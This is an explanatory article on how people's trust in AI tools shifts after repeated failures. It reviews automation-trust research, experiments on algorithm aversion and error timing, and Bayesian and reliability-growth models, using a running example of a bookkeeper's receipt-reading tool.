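# How trust in AI systems changes after repeated failures

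## What does it mean to trust an AI system?

Trust in an AI system is a person's belief that the system will do what they need when they cannot be sure of the outcome. People often have reason to reconsider that belief, because chatbots sometimes state falsehoods fluently and coding assistants sometimes write programs with hidden faults. Such a failure can change what a person thinks of the current system. It can also change what they expect of future versions, because AI companies often replace their systems and usually present each new version as an improvement. Engineers and psychologists studied trust in machines in process plants, ships and aircraft for decades before chatbots existed, and research on AI still borrows much of their vocabulary.

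The people who hold these beliefs differ in how much of an AI system they can see. AI developers build models, the trained programs at the core of AI systems, and can inspect training runs and internal test results. Programmers use AI tools to write software and mostly see the code these tools produce. Other users ask chatbots for recipes, summaries or medical advice, and may know little about how a model works. The names of the first two groups are easy to confuse because software research often calls programmers "developers", as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) does.

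### Trust, reliance and calibration

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI tool that reads photographs of receipts and enters the totals in the accounts. It gets 98% of totals right on printed receipts and 70% on handwritten ones. These figures measure its reliability, which is how often a system does a given task correctly under given conditions. Because reliability depends on the task and conditions, an average of the two figures would understate how well the tool reads printed receipts and overstate how well it reads handwritten ones.

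The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and stands to lose something. For example, a bookkeeper trusts an AI tool when she believes its next total will be right before she has seen the receipt. She would not need to trust the tool if she could confirm every total at a glance.

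The bookkeeper relies on the tool when she accepts a total without looking at it, whatever she would tell a colleague about the tool. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. They can differ because reliance also depends on factors such as workload, lack of time, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of switching the machine on. The bookkeeper may distrust the handwritten totals and still accept them unchecked on the last evening of the tax year.

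Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. The bookkeeper has it if she expects about 2 errors in 100 printed receipts and about 30 in 100 handwritten ones. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two properties that matter after a failure. Resolution is the degree to which trust changes when capability changes, so a person with poor resolution trusts a tool that is right 70 times in 100 about as much as one that is right 98 times. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If the bookkeeper's trust has low specificity, she begins to doubt the tool on printed receipts after it misreads a scrawled taxi receipt. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, applies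 Lee and See's model to chatbots that state falsehoods and advises users to match their checking to the context.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring the automation or to make biased decisions. For example, a bookkeeper misuses a receipt-reading tool if she files the totals it reads from handwritten receipts without checking them. Her decision to type in every printed receipt by hand because the tool once misread one would be disuse. This kind of disuse overlaps with algorithm aversion, which is choosing a worse human judge over a better algorithm, typically after seeing the algorithm err. Lee and See give industry examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran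 aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms, warnings given when nothing is wrong, as a common cause of disuse. They trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. The receipt tool, for example, might also flag suspected forgeries, catching every real one but wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest receipts. If 10 receipts in 10,000 are forgeries, the bookkeeper will see about 500 false alarms and 10 true ones, and she may well stop reading the alerts. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the people who must work with the result. A manager might, for instance, send all receipts through the tool and leave the staff no time to check them. Such abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

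These terms suit the receipt tool because its task has a right answer. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that older research dealt mostly with machines that performed bounded tasks with fairly easily measured output. Conversation with a chatbot is open-ended, and a chatbot with memory changes its behaviour in response to the user. The definitions still apply, but nobody can state a chatbot's reliability on "advice" the way they can count misread receipts. This makes calibration harder to achieve and harder for researchers to verify.

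### Present reliability and expected improvement

A person who uses an AI system holds one belief about how often it fails now and another, called expected improvement, about how often it or its next version will fail later. A bookkeeper might think her AI tool reads handwriting poorly and type in handwritten receipts herself. If the company has announced a version trained on much more handwriting, she might also expect the tool to be good next year and renew her subscription. These two beliefs do not conflict because they are about different versions of the tool.

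If the new version also gets 70 handwritten totals in 100 right, she has no reason to change her estimate of present reliability, but she has reason to expect less improvement, because an attempt to fix a known fault has failed. The reverse can also happen. If a new version misreads a kind of receipt the old one handled well, she will think the tool is less reliable now, but she may still expect the company to fix it soon. Present reliability should decide whether she checks today's receipts. Expected improvement matters for longer commitments, such as whether to train her staff on the tool or, for an AI developer, whether to fund another year of work on a fault.

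The belief that a system is reliable now and the belief that it will improve also rest on different evidence. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Past performance is the best guide to present reliability, but a future version has no record yet, so people must judge it from past rates of progress, some understanding of how the system works, and its makers' intentions. In one experiment Lee and See report, a description of an automatic system's purpose led operators to trust it highly before they had much experience with it. By their account, trust can be fragile when it rests on only one basis and tends to be sturdier when it rests on several. A user who expects improvement only because a company announced it therefore has little reason to keep expecting it when the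 announcement proves wrong.

AI developers have two main reasons to expect fewer failures. One is training, which sets a model's behaviour using data and feedback. During training, a computer adjusts a very large number of values in the model, step by step, so that its outputs come closer to the examples or score better with the people or programs that grade them. Developers can run further rounds of training to remove faults they know about. If the receipt tool confuses a handwritten 1 with a 7, its developers can collect thousands of such digits with the correct readings and train it on them. They can reasonably expect fewer errors afterwards, but the model may learn those digits and still misread other styles of handwriting, or may become less accurate elsewhere.

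The other is oversight, in which people or other software check a system's work and can correct or stop it. Oversight can reduce failures even when the model stays the same. If the tool misreads 10 totals in 100 and a reviewer catches 8 of them, only 2 wrong totals reach the accounts. The mistakes the reviewer finds can also be used in training. But oversight depends on how closely people look, which depends partly on trust. Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators of automated controls monitored the automation less the more they trusted it. If the reviewer grows comfortable with the tool and catches only 4 of the 10 errors, 6 wrong totals reach the accounts, even though the tool is no worse.

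### Why stated trust and reliance need separate measures

Researchers can test whether a failure has damaged trust by asking people questions, watching what they do, or recording signs such as heart rate. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, classify these measures as self-report, behavioural and physiological. In some settings, a questionnaire can nearly substitute for observing behaviour. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust and use, and their operators took over by hand when they distrusted the automation.

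Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found that the correlation across people between reported trust in automation and dependence on it was quite low on average. In experiments that raised the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a gap in the other direction, in which reliance responded to changes in an automated aid's reliability but reported trust did not. They analysed data from 80 people who judged whether blue or orange squares were more common in images that held the two colours in a ratio of 51 to 49. Each person gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100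 percent for half the participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the rest. Every ten images, participants rated on a sliding scale how far they could trust the aid, and these ratings stayed flat in both groups. Reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer, drifted upwards with the improving aid and downwards with the worsening one. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

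The behaviour in that experiment may not reflect any judgement of the aid. When a good aid disagrees with someone, that person has usually made a mistake, and may have felt unsure before the recommendation appeared. People could therefore switch answers more often without noticing that the aid had improved. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge even their own performance. From a questionnaire alone, the changes in reliability would have appeared to have no effect on people.

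Studies of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, show a similar gap between trust and reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows a model's claims about scholarly papers next to the evidence for them. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A study this small could easily miss a modest change. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who thought human teachers were more credible than AI but turned to AI more often. The students feared looking foolish in front of a teacher, and the chatbot was always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," said one student who called it terrible at mathematics. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show why a failure might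 lower someone's trust without changing their habits.

Behaviour is no better as a measure of trust. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies that treat a programmer's acceptance of AI-written code as a sign of trust. A programmer may accept code only because a deadline is near. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes a similar limit in records of chatbot conversations, which show what users type next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions.

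Measuring exactly how often people rely on an AI system doesn't show whether they relied on it at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Suppose two bookkeepers each accept 80 of 100 totals from a tool that gets 80 right. One accepts exactly the 80 correct totals. The other accepts 60 correct totals and all 20 wrong ones, and so over-relies 20 times and under-relies 20 times by rejecting the remaining correct totals. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of these used novices, so researchers know much less about how experienced professionals sort good advice from bad.

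### Trust in the system and trust in the company

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. In the tradition that Baltes and colleagues describe, trusting someone means risking betrayal, and a system without consciousness cannot betray anyone. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, dismissed the term "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense. Lee and See's definition avoids this problem because it concerns only whether the system will serve a person's goals under uncertainty. They accept that automation has no intentions but observe that it embodies those of its designers. A user who worries about honesty or loyalty therefore has good reason to consider the company behind the system.

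*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developers. It also distinguishes competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills for its job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. The bookkeeper, for example, might think the receipt tool is excellent but suspect the company of selling her clients' data.

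Survey researchers have reason to ask separately about trust in AI systems and trust in the companies that make them. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) did so in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using American data from 2023. *Conditional Values* (2026) also warns that trust in a system's competence and trust in technology companies are not interchangeable. Whether people use a product is a poor guide to whether they trust its maker. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that about half of American adults use chatbots, while about six in ten lack confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly.

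Trust in the company matters most when users judge whether a tool will improve. The bookkeeper can compare totals with receipts whatever she thinks of the company that sells the tool. But she can't check next year's version this way, because most of the training and much of the oversight happen inside the company. The company also decides when to replace the model, and it may not announce the change. Fabes and colleagues count these unannounced updates among the outside decisions that can alter a chatbot without its users' knowledge. After one, the bookkeeper may not realize that last month's totals have become a weaker guide to tomorrow's.

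## How much trust does a failure cost, and do further failures cost more?

In an experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray tracked operators' trust in automation through a series of faults at a simulated pasteurisation plant, which the operators could control automatically or by hand. Their trust grew while the plant ran well, fell when a fault occurred and recovered soon afterwards. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on the same kind of plant, reports that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. A single rating taken straight after a fault can therefore miss part of the loss of trust.

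Operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended partly on their trust in the automation and partly on how well they thought they could run the plant themselves. A confident operator might take over after a fault that a less confident one would tolerate.

### How people come to drop a better algorithm

People can misjudge how their own ability compares with a machine's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to predict real business students' class rank. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the correct answer after each. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students,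 at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer.

The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's on the student task, and 90 to 97 percent larger on the task of ranking US states by airline passengers. Even so, people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the studies, 741 participants saw the model's forecasts next to a human's, and the model did better for 610 of them. This group was still among the least likely to bet on it. People who had watched the model were also less likely to choose it when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the effect.

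Watching a model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while watching a human make mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

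These people had seen the model fail often. In the first study, its forecasts would have earned $1.78 of a possible $10 on average, because fewer than two in ten landed within five percentiles of the actual result. People's own forecasts would have earned $1.38. Anyone who expected a "sophisticated" model to be right most of the time had good reason to lower their opinion of it, but was wrong not to lower their opinion of their own forecasting as well.

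### Why a failure must be noticed

Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every forecast, but most users of AI do not, and an error can reduce their trust only if they find out about it. The bookkeeper's receipt-reading tool, for example, gets 30 of 100 handwritten totals wrong. If she checks every total, she finds all 30 errors. If she checks one in ten, she finds about 3, and if she checks none, she finds none unless a client complains.

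*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an adviser's earlier errors affect whether people accept its later advice. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice on five of them. The adviser was usually a language model that exchanged text messages with them and was instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person, and the researchers recorded whether the person switched to its answer.

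In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95 percent of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80 percent, and the one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61 percent. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback, and the three advisers were about equally persuasive, at 90, 88 and 89 percent.

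Students felt unsure about the final question in the first two experiments, so they may have been ready to follow almost anyone. To rule this out, the third experiment used the question that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who conversed with the adviser and received feedback, it persuaded 67 percent if it had always been right before and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 48 percent, compared with 38 percent for the one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance.

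The adviser was wrong in the last conversation, and 67 percent of these students followed it, giving up a correct answer they had been sure of. They had learned from feedback that its record was good. Feedback made students less likely to be misled by an adviser that had already failed, but more likely to be misled the first time a reliable one failed.

People can also notice errors without feedback. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which people could not tell from the adviser's earlier record whether it was right this time. Among people who began with the right answer, language models persuaded an estimated 82 percent of those who were 50 percent confident, but only 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. Knowing the subject therefore offers some protection, but people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

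People may not change their behaviour even when they vaguely sense that something is wrong. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated how often each adviser made incorrect statements on a seven-point scale. They gave the adviser that was always wrong a 4.0 and the one that was always right a 3.0, but followed both equally often.

People can also miss the failures that would reduce their trust, because they check a trusted system less, as Muir and Moray found. A bookkeeper who stops checking the system because she has found no errors won't notice later ones. Her trust may then survive many failures and fall sharply when an auditor finds them all at once.

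### Whether later failures cost as much as the first

Researchers can measure lost trust in money by asking people to pay to use a system. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams. Participants watched the tool fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

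Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids clearly fell as errors increased, but only slightly. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and cared only about their average winnings, would bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Every two additional errors in ten reduced the tool's value by 10 cents but lowered bids by only about 3. In Lee and See's terms, trust had poor resolution, since people bid far too little for the best tool and only slightly too little for the worst. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill at that. The experiment also had no group that saw zero errors, so it cannot show how much the first error lowered bids.

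In an experiment reported in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, in which nothing went wrong, and 5.69 after the first failure. The second and third failures brought no further statistically significant change.

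People may have adjusted their expectations once and then found later failures unsurprising. But the third and fifth puzzles went smoothly, which may have restored some trust before the next failure lowered it again. The robot also admitted some of its failures and ignored others, which affected the ratings. The study supports the claim that the first failure reduced trust the most. It gives weaker support to the idea that later failures don't reduce trust further, because a system that fails three times without a success in between might lose more.

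In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students kept learning the correct answer from one conversation to the next. When the adviser that was always wrong disagreed with students, it persuaded 56 percent of them in the first conversation and 35 percent in the fourth. For the adviser that was right half the time, the share fell from 77 to 54 percent. Further failures can therefore keep reducing trust as long as people notice them, though neither decline suggests that each failure reduces trust more than the one before.

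A poor start may do lasting damage to trust. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, gave people 300 trials of a colour-judging task with an automated aid, much like the task in Holland and colleagues' study. Trust fell when the aid's reliability declined from 100 to 50 percent, but it also fell when reliability improved from 50 to 100 percent. It rose when reliability improved from 70 to 100 percent. Holland and colleagues found flat ratings instead of falling ones, but trust did not rise in either experiment when the aid began at 50 percent, which is no better than chance on a choice between two colours. People who first use a system at that stage may decide it is useless and pay little attention when it gets better, which is a risk for any company that releases a product early and plans to improve it after release.

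### Which errors cost the most

One error can reduce trust more or less depending on its consequences and when it occurs. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, with an AI classifier's verdict on every image. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. For most of them, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image, while the rest saw no error. The error came first, last or at a random point, and was severe or mild according to ratings by a separate group of 117 people.

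Average trust was 2.72 out of 5 when a severe false alarm came last, and 3.35 when a mild one came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Significant differences between individual conditions appeared only in the military scenario, where people may have felt that more was at stake. When Freel and colleagues excluded participants who had seen no error, severity and timing each still had an effect, but the evidence that a late error is especially harmful when it is severe became weaker (p = 0.08).

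A late error might do more damage because it is fresh in the memory or because the classifier has had no chance to make up for it. Participants rated the classifier once, after the last image, so those who saw an early error then saw up to 13 correct verdicts before giving their rating, while those who saw a late one saw none. Comments from the social media group fit the second explanation, since some participants who saw an error on the first image said they warmed to the classifier as it got the others right. However, Freel and colleagues cite research by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors by a companion robot did more damage at the start of an interaction than at the end.

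The effect of a failure on trust can depend on how severe the previous failure was. The robot studied by Tabatabaei and colleagues sometimes froze for 15 seconds, which participants considered mild, and sometimes put a piece in the wrong place or closed its gripper on nothing, which they considered severe. Severe failures lowered trust more. Trust was also lower after a failure if the previous one had been mild. The researchers suggest that a mild failure leaves people expecting a fairly stable robot, so the next failure surprises them more.

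Varied failures might also damage trust more than a repeated one because they are more surprising. If a robot freezes, then misplaces a piece, then drops one, people may think it could fail at anything, whereas a robot that always drops pieces has one known weakness. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested this by showing 18 people the same failure three times and 36 people three different ones. Trust fell slightly more with varied failures, but the difference was not significant. The only significant difference was in how intelligent the robot seemed after the second failure, and it disappeared by the third. With only 18 people in one group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

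Language models can fail at things people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, while doing well at things people find hard. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to reduce trust more, because such surprising errors might make a system look unpredictable. In their experiment, however, people bid 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be chance. In a questionnaire, people's expectations of what AI would do for them did fall slightly more after errors on simple diagrams.

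The order of the diagrams may explain why bids hardly differed. The diagrams ran roughly from simplest to most complex, or the reverse, so participants could see exactly where the tool failed. A user who knows that a tool fails on simple diagrams can draw those herself and still pay for help with the complex ones. It may be harder for her to tell where a chatbot fails when it answers questions on every subject in no particular order.

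### Whether machines lose more trust than people

Algorithm aversion implies that a failure reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a human. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, found no such difference over ten successive decisions. Their 87 participants managed flood protection for a city. In each round they forecast the height of a river, saw advice, revised their forecast and then learned the true height. Half believed that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from a human expert, though both groups saw the same numbers. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30 percent of their starting money, but the next nine pieces were good.

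The researchers measured the weight that people gave to advice:

weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| ÷ |advice − first forecast|

Someone who first forecasts 200 cm, receives advice of 300 cm and settles on 240 cm has moved 40 of a possible 100 cm, so the weight given to the advice is 0.4. Between the first and second rounds, this weight changed by about the same amount whether people thought the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. From the second round to the tenth, it grew by about 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, and by 0.32 more once the researchers allowed for people's initial expectations. Those differences are large relative to the average weight of 0.36, but they come from 76 people, and the 0.28 difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Leffrang and colleagues also accept that a larger sample might have revealed an immediate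 aversion to the algorithm.

In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, being right only half the time reduced a language model's persuasiveness far more than that of human advisers, but the model still did no worse than the humans. The advisers were other participants recruited online, and all 263 decision-makers received feedback. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 90 percent of people if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's rate also had further to fall, because in first conversations that began with a disagreement, it persuaded 83 percent of people and human advisers persuaded 50 percent. The human advisers often knew little about the questions, which may have stopped them from benefiting when they were right.

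Several differences in design could explain why these results differ from those of Dietvorst and colleagues. One is the decision people had to make. Dietvorst's participants had to choose either the model or themselves for all ten paid forecasts, so a modest loss of confidence could reverse their choice. In the first study, people who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 2.49 and in themselves at 2.60. The model had fallen from a clear lead to just behind. Leffrang's participants could move part of the way towards the advice in every round, so the same loss of confidence would have shifted their forecasts by a few centimetres.

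The failures also differed. Dietvorst's participants watched a model err repeatedly on a task where accurate prediction was hardly possible. Leffrang's participants saw one bad forecast followed by a run of good ones, along with the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they had good reason to treat the first forecast as a fluke. Leffrang and colleagues also called their human adviser an expert, which may have raised expectations of that adviser and biased the comparison against the human.

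Together, the experiments suggest that people's prejudice against machines that err depends on the circumstances. People are most likely to abandon a better machine when its errors are frequent and visible, when they must accept or reject it outright, and when they have examined the alternative less closely than the machine.

### When worse advice does not lower trust

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), a study from Paderborn University, appears to show trust rising as a system becomes less accurate. Its 131 participants sorted images, either telling real photographs from AI-generated ones or assigning geometric shapes to two types. They first worked alone and later received what they believed was AI advice. The advice was about 90 percent accurate for the first 72 images, dropped to 75, then 60, then 45 percent over the next 72, and returned to 90 percent for the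 last 72. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the experiment.

According to the study's abstract, trust rose and distrust fell "following the decline in AI's classification quality". But in the detailed results, trust was lower than before at the third questionnaire, which came at the end of the stretch of bad advice. Both statements could be true if trust dipped and then rose once the good advice returned, but the other comparisons between questionnaires showed no clear change in trust. The study is therefore poor evidence that bad advice makes people more trusting, though it does suggest that a steep fall in quality can reduce trust surprisingly little.

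Lack of feedback is a likely reason. Peters and Scharlau describe feedback only for the practice trials, so participants probably had to spot bad advice by looking at the image. They had some success, accepting 86 percent of correct advice and 45 percent of incorrect advice. The decline was also gradual and followed a good start, and the second questionnaire came after only one of the three bad blocks.

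Half the participants had been told to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to use the advice. The instruction did not help, since they gained slightly less from correct advice than the others did and incorrect advice harmed them about as much. Users can't tell which answer is wrong from a general warning that AI makes mistakes, like those many chatbots display.

### What short experiments leave out

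Most of these experiments lasted under an hour, and the participants were new to the system, with no established habits in using it and no work that depended on it. An experiment with three failures in half an hour cannot show how people can learn to live with a system's faults over a longer period. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe research by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more over time, because they had learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections.

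Feedback in the laboratory is also unusually clear. A participant learns within seconds that the river reached a certain height or that the answer was B. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people may learn the outcome late or never, and it may have several causes. Someone who doesn't get a job after a chatbot helped with the application cannot tell whether the chatbot's help was the reason. The experiments with feedback therefore probably overstate how quickly ordinary users lose trust in a bad system. Their low stakes would tend to have the opposite effect, since losing a few cents or misjudging an image in an imaginary military post is much less serious than filing a false tax return.

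The experiments provide the least evidence about expected improvement, because none of them offered people a new version of the system or a developer's promise to fix a fault. Other research suggests that people may be more willing to forgive a fault they expect to disappear. Dietvorst and colleagues list earlier explanations for algorithm aversion, including the belief that human forecasters improve with experience while algorithms cannot learn. Leffrang and colleagues cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues (2021) in which people relied more on an algorithm after they had watched it learn and improve.

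## How far should expectations fall after a run of failures?

Laboratory experiments show that people lose trust after failures, but they rarely show whether people lose too much. To judge that, researchers need to know how far a reasonable person would lower her expectations after seeing the same results. Probability theory provides a standard, which is simplest when a system's reliability stays the same and its failures are independent of one another. AI systems often meet neither condition, so researchers need to adjust the standard for them.

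### Counting successes and failures

A bookkeeper might expect her receipt-reading tool to get 90 percent of totals right because she has checked hundreds of them, or only because a friend told her so. An error should change her mind more in the second case. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), records both her estimate and how firmly she holds it. Here a counts successes and b counts failures, and both can include imagined results that stand for what she believed before she had any evidence. Her estimate is the mean of the distribution:

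expected reliability = a ÷ (a + b)

Each correct total adds 1 to a, and each wrong one adds 1 to b. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

Suppose she starts at Beta(18, 2). She expects the tool to be right 90 percent of the time, and her belief is as firm as if it rested on 20 results. Three wrong totals in a row take her to Beta(18, 5), with a mean of 18 ÷ 23, or about 78 percent. She then needs 27 correct totals in a row to get back to 90 percent, at Beta(45, 5).

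The return takes so much longer than the fall because the two kinds of result move her belief by different amounts. If m is her current estimate, then:

fall after a failure = m ÷ (a + b + 1)

rise after a success = (1 − m) ÷ (a + b + 1)

When a user estimates that a tool is right 90 percent of the time, one failure moves her estimate nine times as far as one success. If her belief is Beta(18, 2), a failure lowers the estimate by 4.3 percentage points, while a success raises it by only about 0.5 because she already expected it. If the tool really is right nine times in ten, the small rises will roughly offset the large falls, and her estimate will stay about where it is.

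People who already think a system is good should lose more confidence after a failure than they gain after a success, so a sharp fall in trust is not in itself a bias. If they expect the system to be right half the time, a success and a failure should change their confidence by the same amount. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports a similar pattern among people who watched a robot clear a table. The more they trusted the robot, the more trust they lost when it failed and the less they gained when it succeeded.

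Bias would mean counting a failure as more than one failure. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, allowed for this by adding a weight ws to a after each success and a weight wf to b after each failure. They fitted the model to 39 people who each worked through 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones' threat detectors were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, and people rated their trust after every trial. In general, wf was larger than ws. If a system's true reliability is r, trust in this model eventually settles at:

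r × ws ÷ (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

With equal weights, this is r. If failures count double, trust in a system that is right 90 percent of the time settles at 82 percent, however long its record grows. The level where trust settles is therefore a better test of bias than how steeply it first falls. But a trust rating can also reflect the consequences of failure. Someone may know that a detector is right 90 percent of the time and still rate it lower because a missed threat could be disastrous. The model also fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang called one group "oscillators" because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers" because their trust stayed low throughout.

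### How much a clean record can prove

After a bad run, users may want to know what a new run of successes proves without relying on anything they believed before. Suppose a system completes n independent tasks without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each task, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about:

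3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty tasks without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1 percent. The 27 correct totals that restored the bookkeeper's estimate to 90 percent are, on their own, consistent with an error rate of up to about 11 percent.

To show that the tool's error rate on printed receipts is below 2 percent, she would need about 150 correct totals in a row. A tool with an error rate of exactly 2 percent would produce such a run only about 5 times in 100. Even a tool with an error rate of 0.5 percent would fail the test slightly more often than it passed. She could allow one error, but she would then need a longer record. To show that the error rate is below 1 percent, for example, she would need about 470 tasks instead of about 300.

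The rule requires the most evidence for rare, serious failures. To show that a program deletes the wrong file less than once in 10,000 tasks, someone would need about 30,000 tasks without such a deletion. Few users will ever run that many. To be confident that the developer has removed such a fault, they need records from many people or good reason to believe the repair works.

### Why failures can continue while a system improves

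The Beta model and the 3 ÷ n rule both assume that the failure rate stays the same. Engineers who test new machines usually hope that it won't, because they repair the faults they find. They call the resulting fall in the failure rate reliability growth, and often describe it with a power law:

N(t) = λt^β

The expected number of failures by task t is N(t) = λt^β, where λ sets the scale and β determines how the failure rate changes. The failure rate at task t is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β − 1), which is constant if β is 1 and falls over time if β is below 1.

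Suppose an AI tool has failed 20 times by task 100 and 40 times by task 400. Fitting the curve λt^β to these cumulative counts, where t is the number of tasks, gives β = 0.5 and λ = 2. The fitted failure rate halves from 0.10 at task 100 to 0.05 at task 400, even though the user has seen another 20 failures. Luck is an unlikely explanation for this drop, because at a constant rate only about 10 of the 40 failures would fall in the first 100 tasks, and the chance of 20 or more falling there is less than one in a thousand.

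A user could easily miss this improvement. If she remembers the failures but not the number of tasks between them, she will recall 20 early failures and 20 later ones and conclude that nothing has changed. If she counts all 400 tasks equally, as the Beta model does, she will expect a failure rate of about 10 percent, twice the current rate. Older failures should count for less when developers have been repairing the system.

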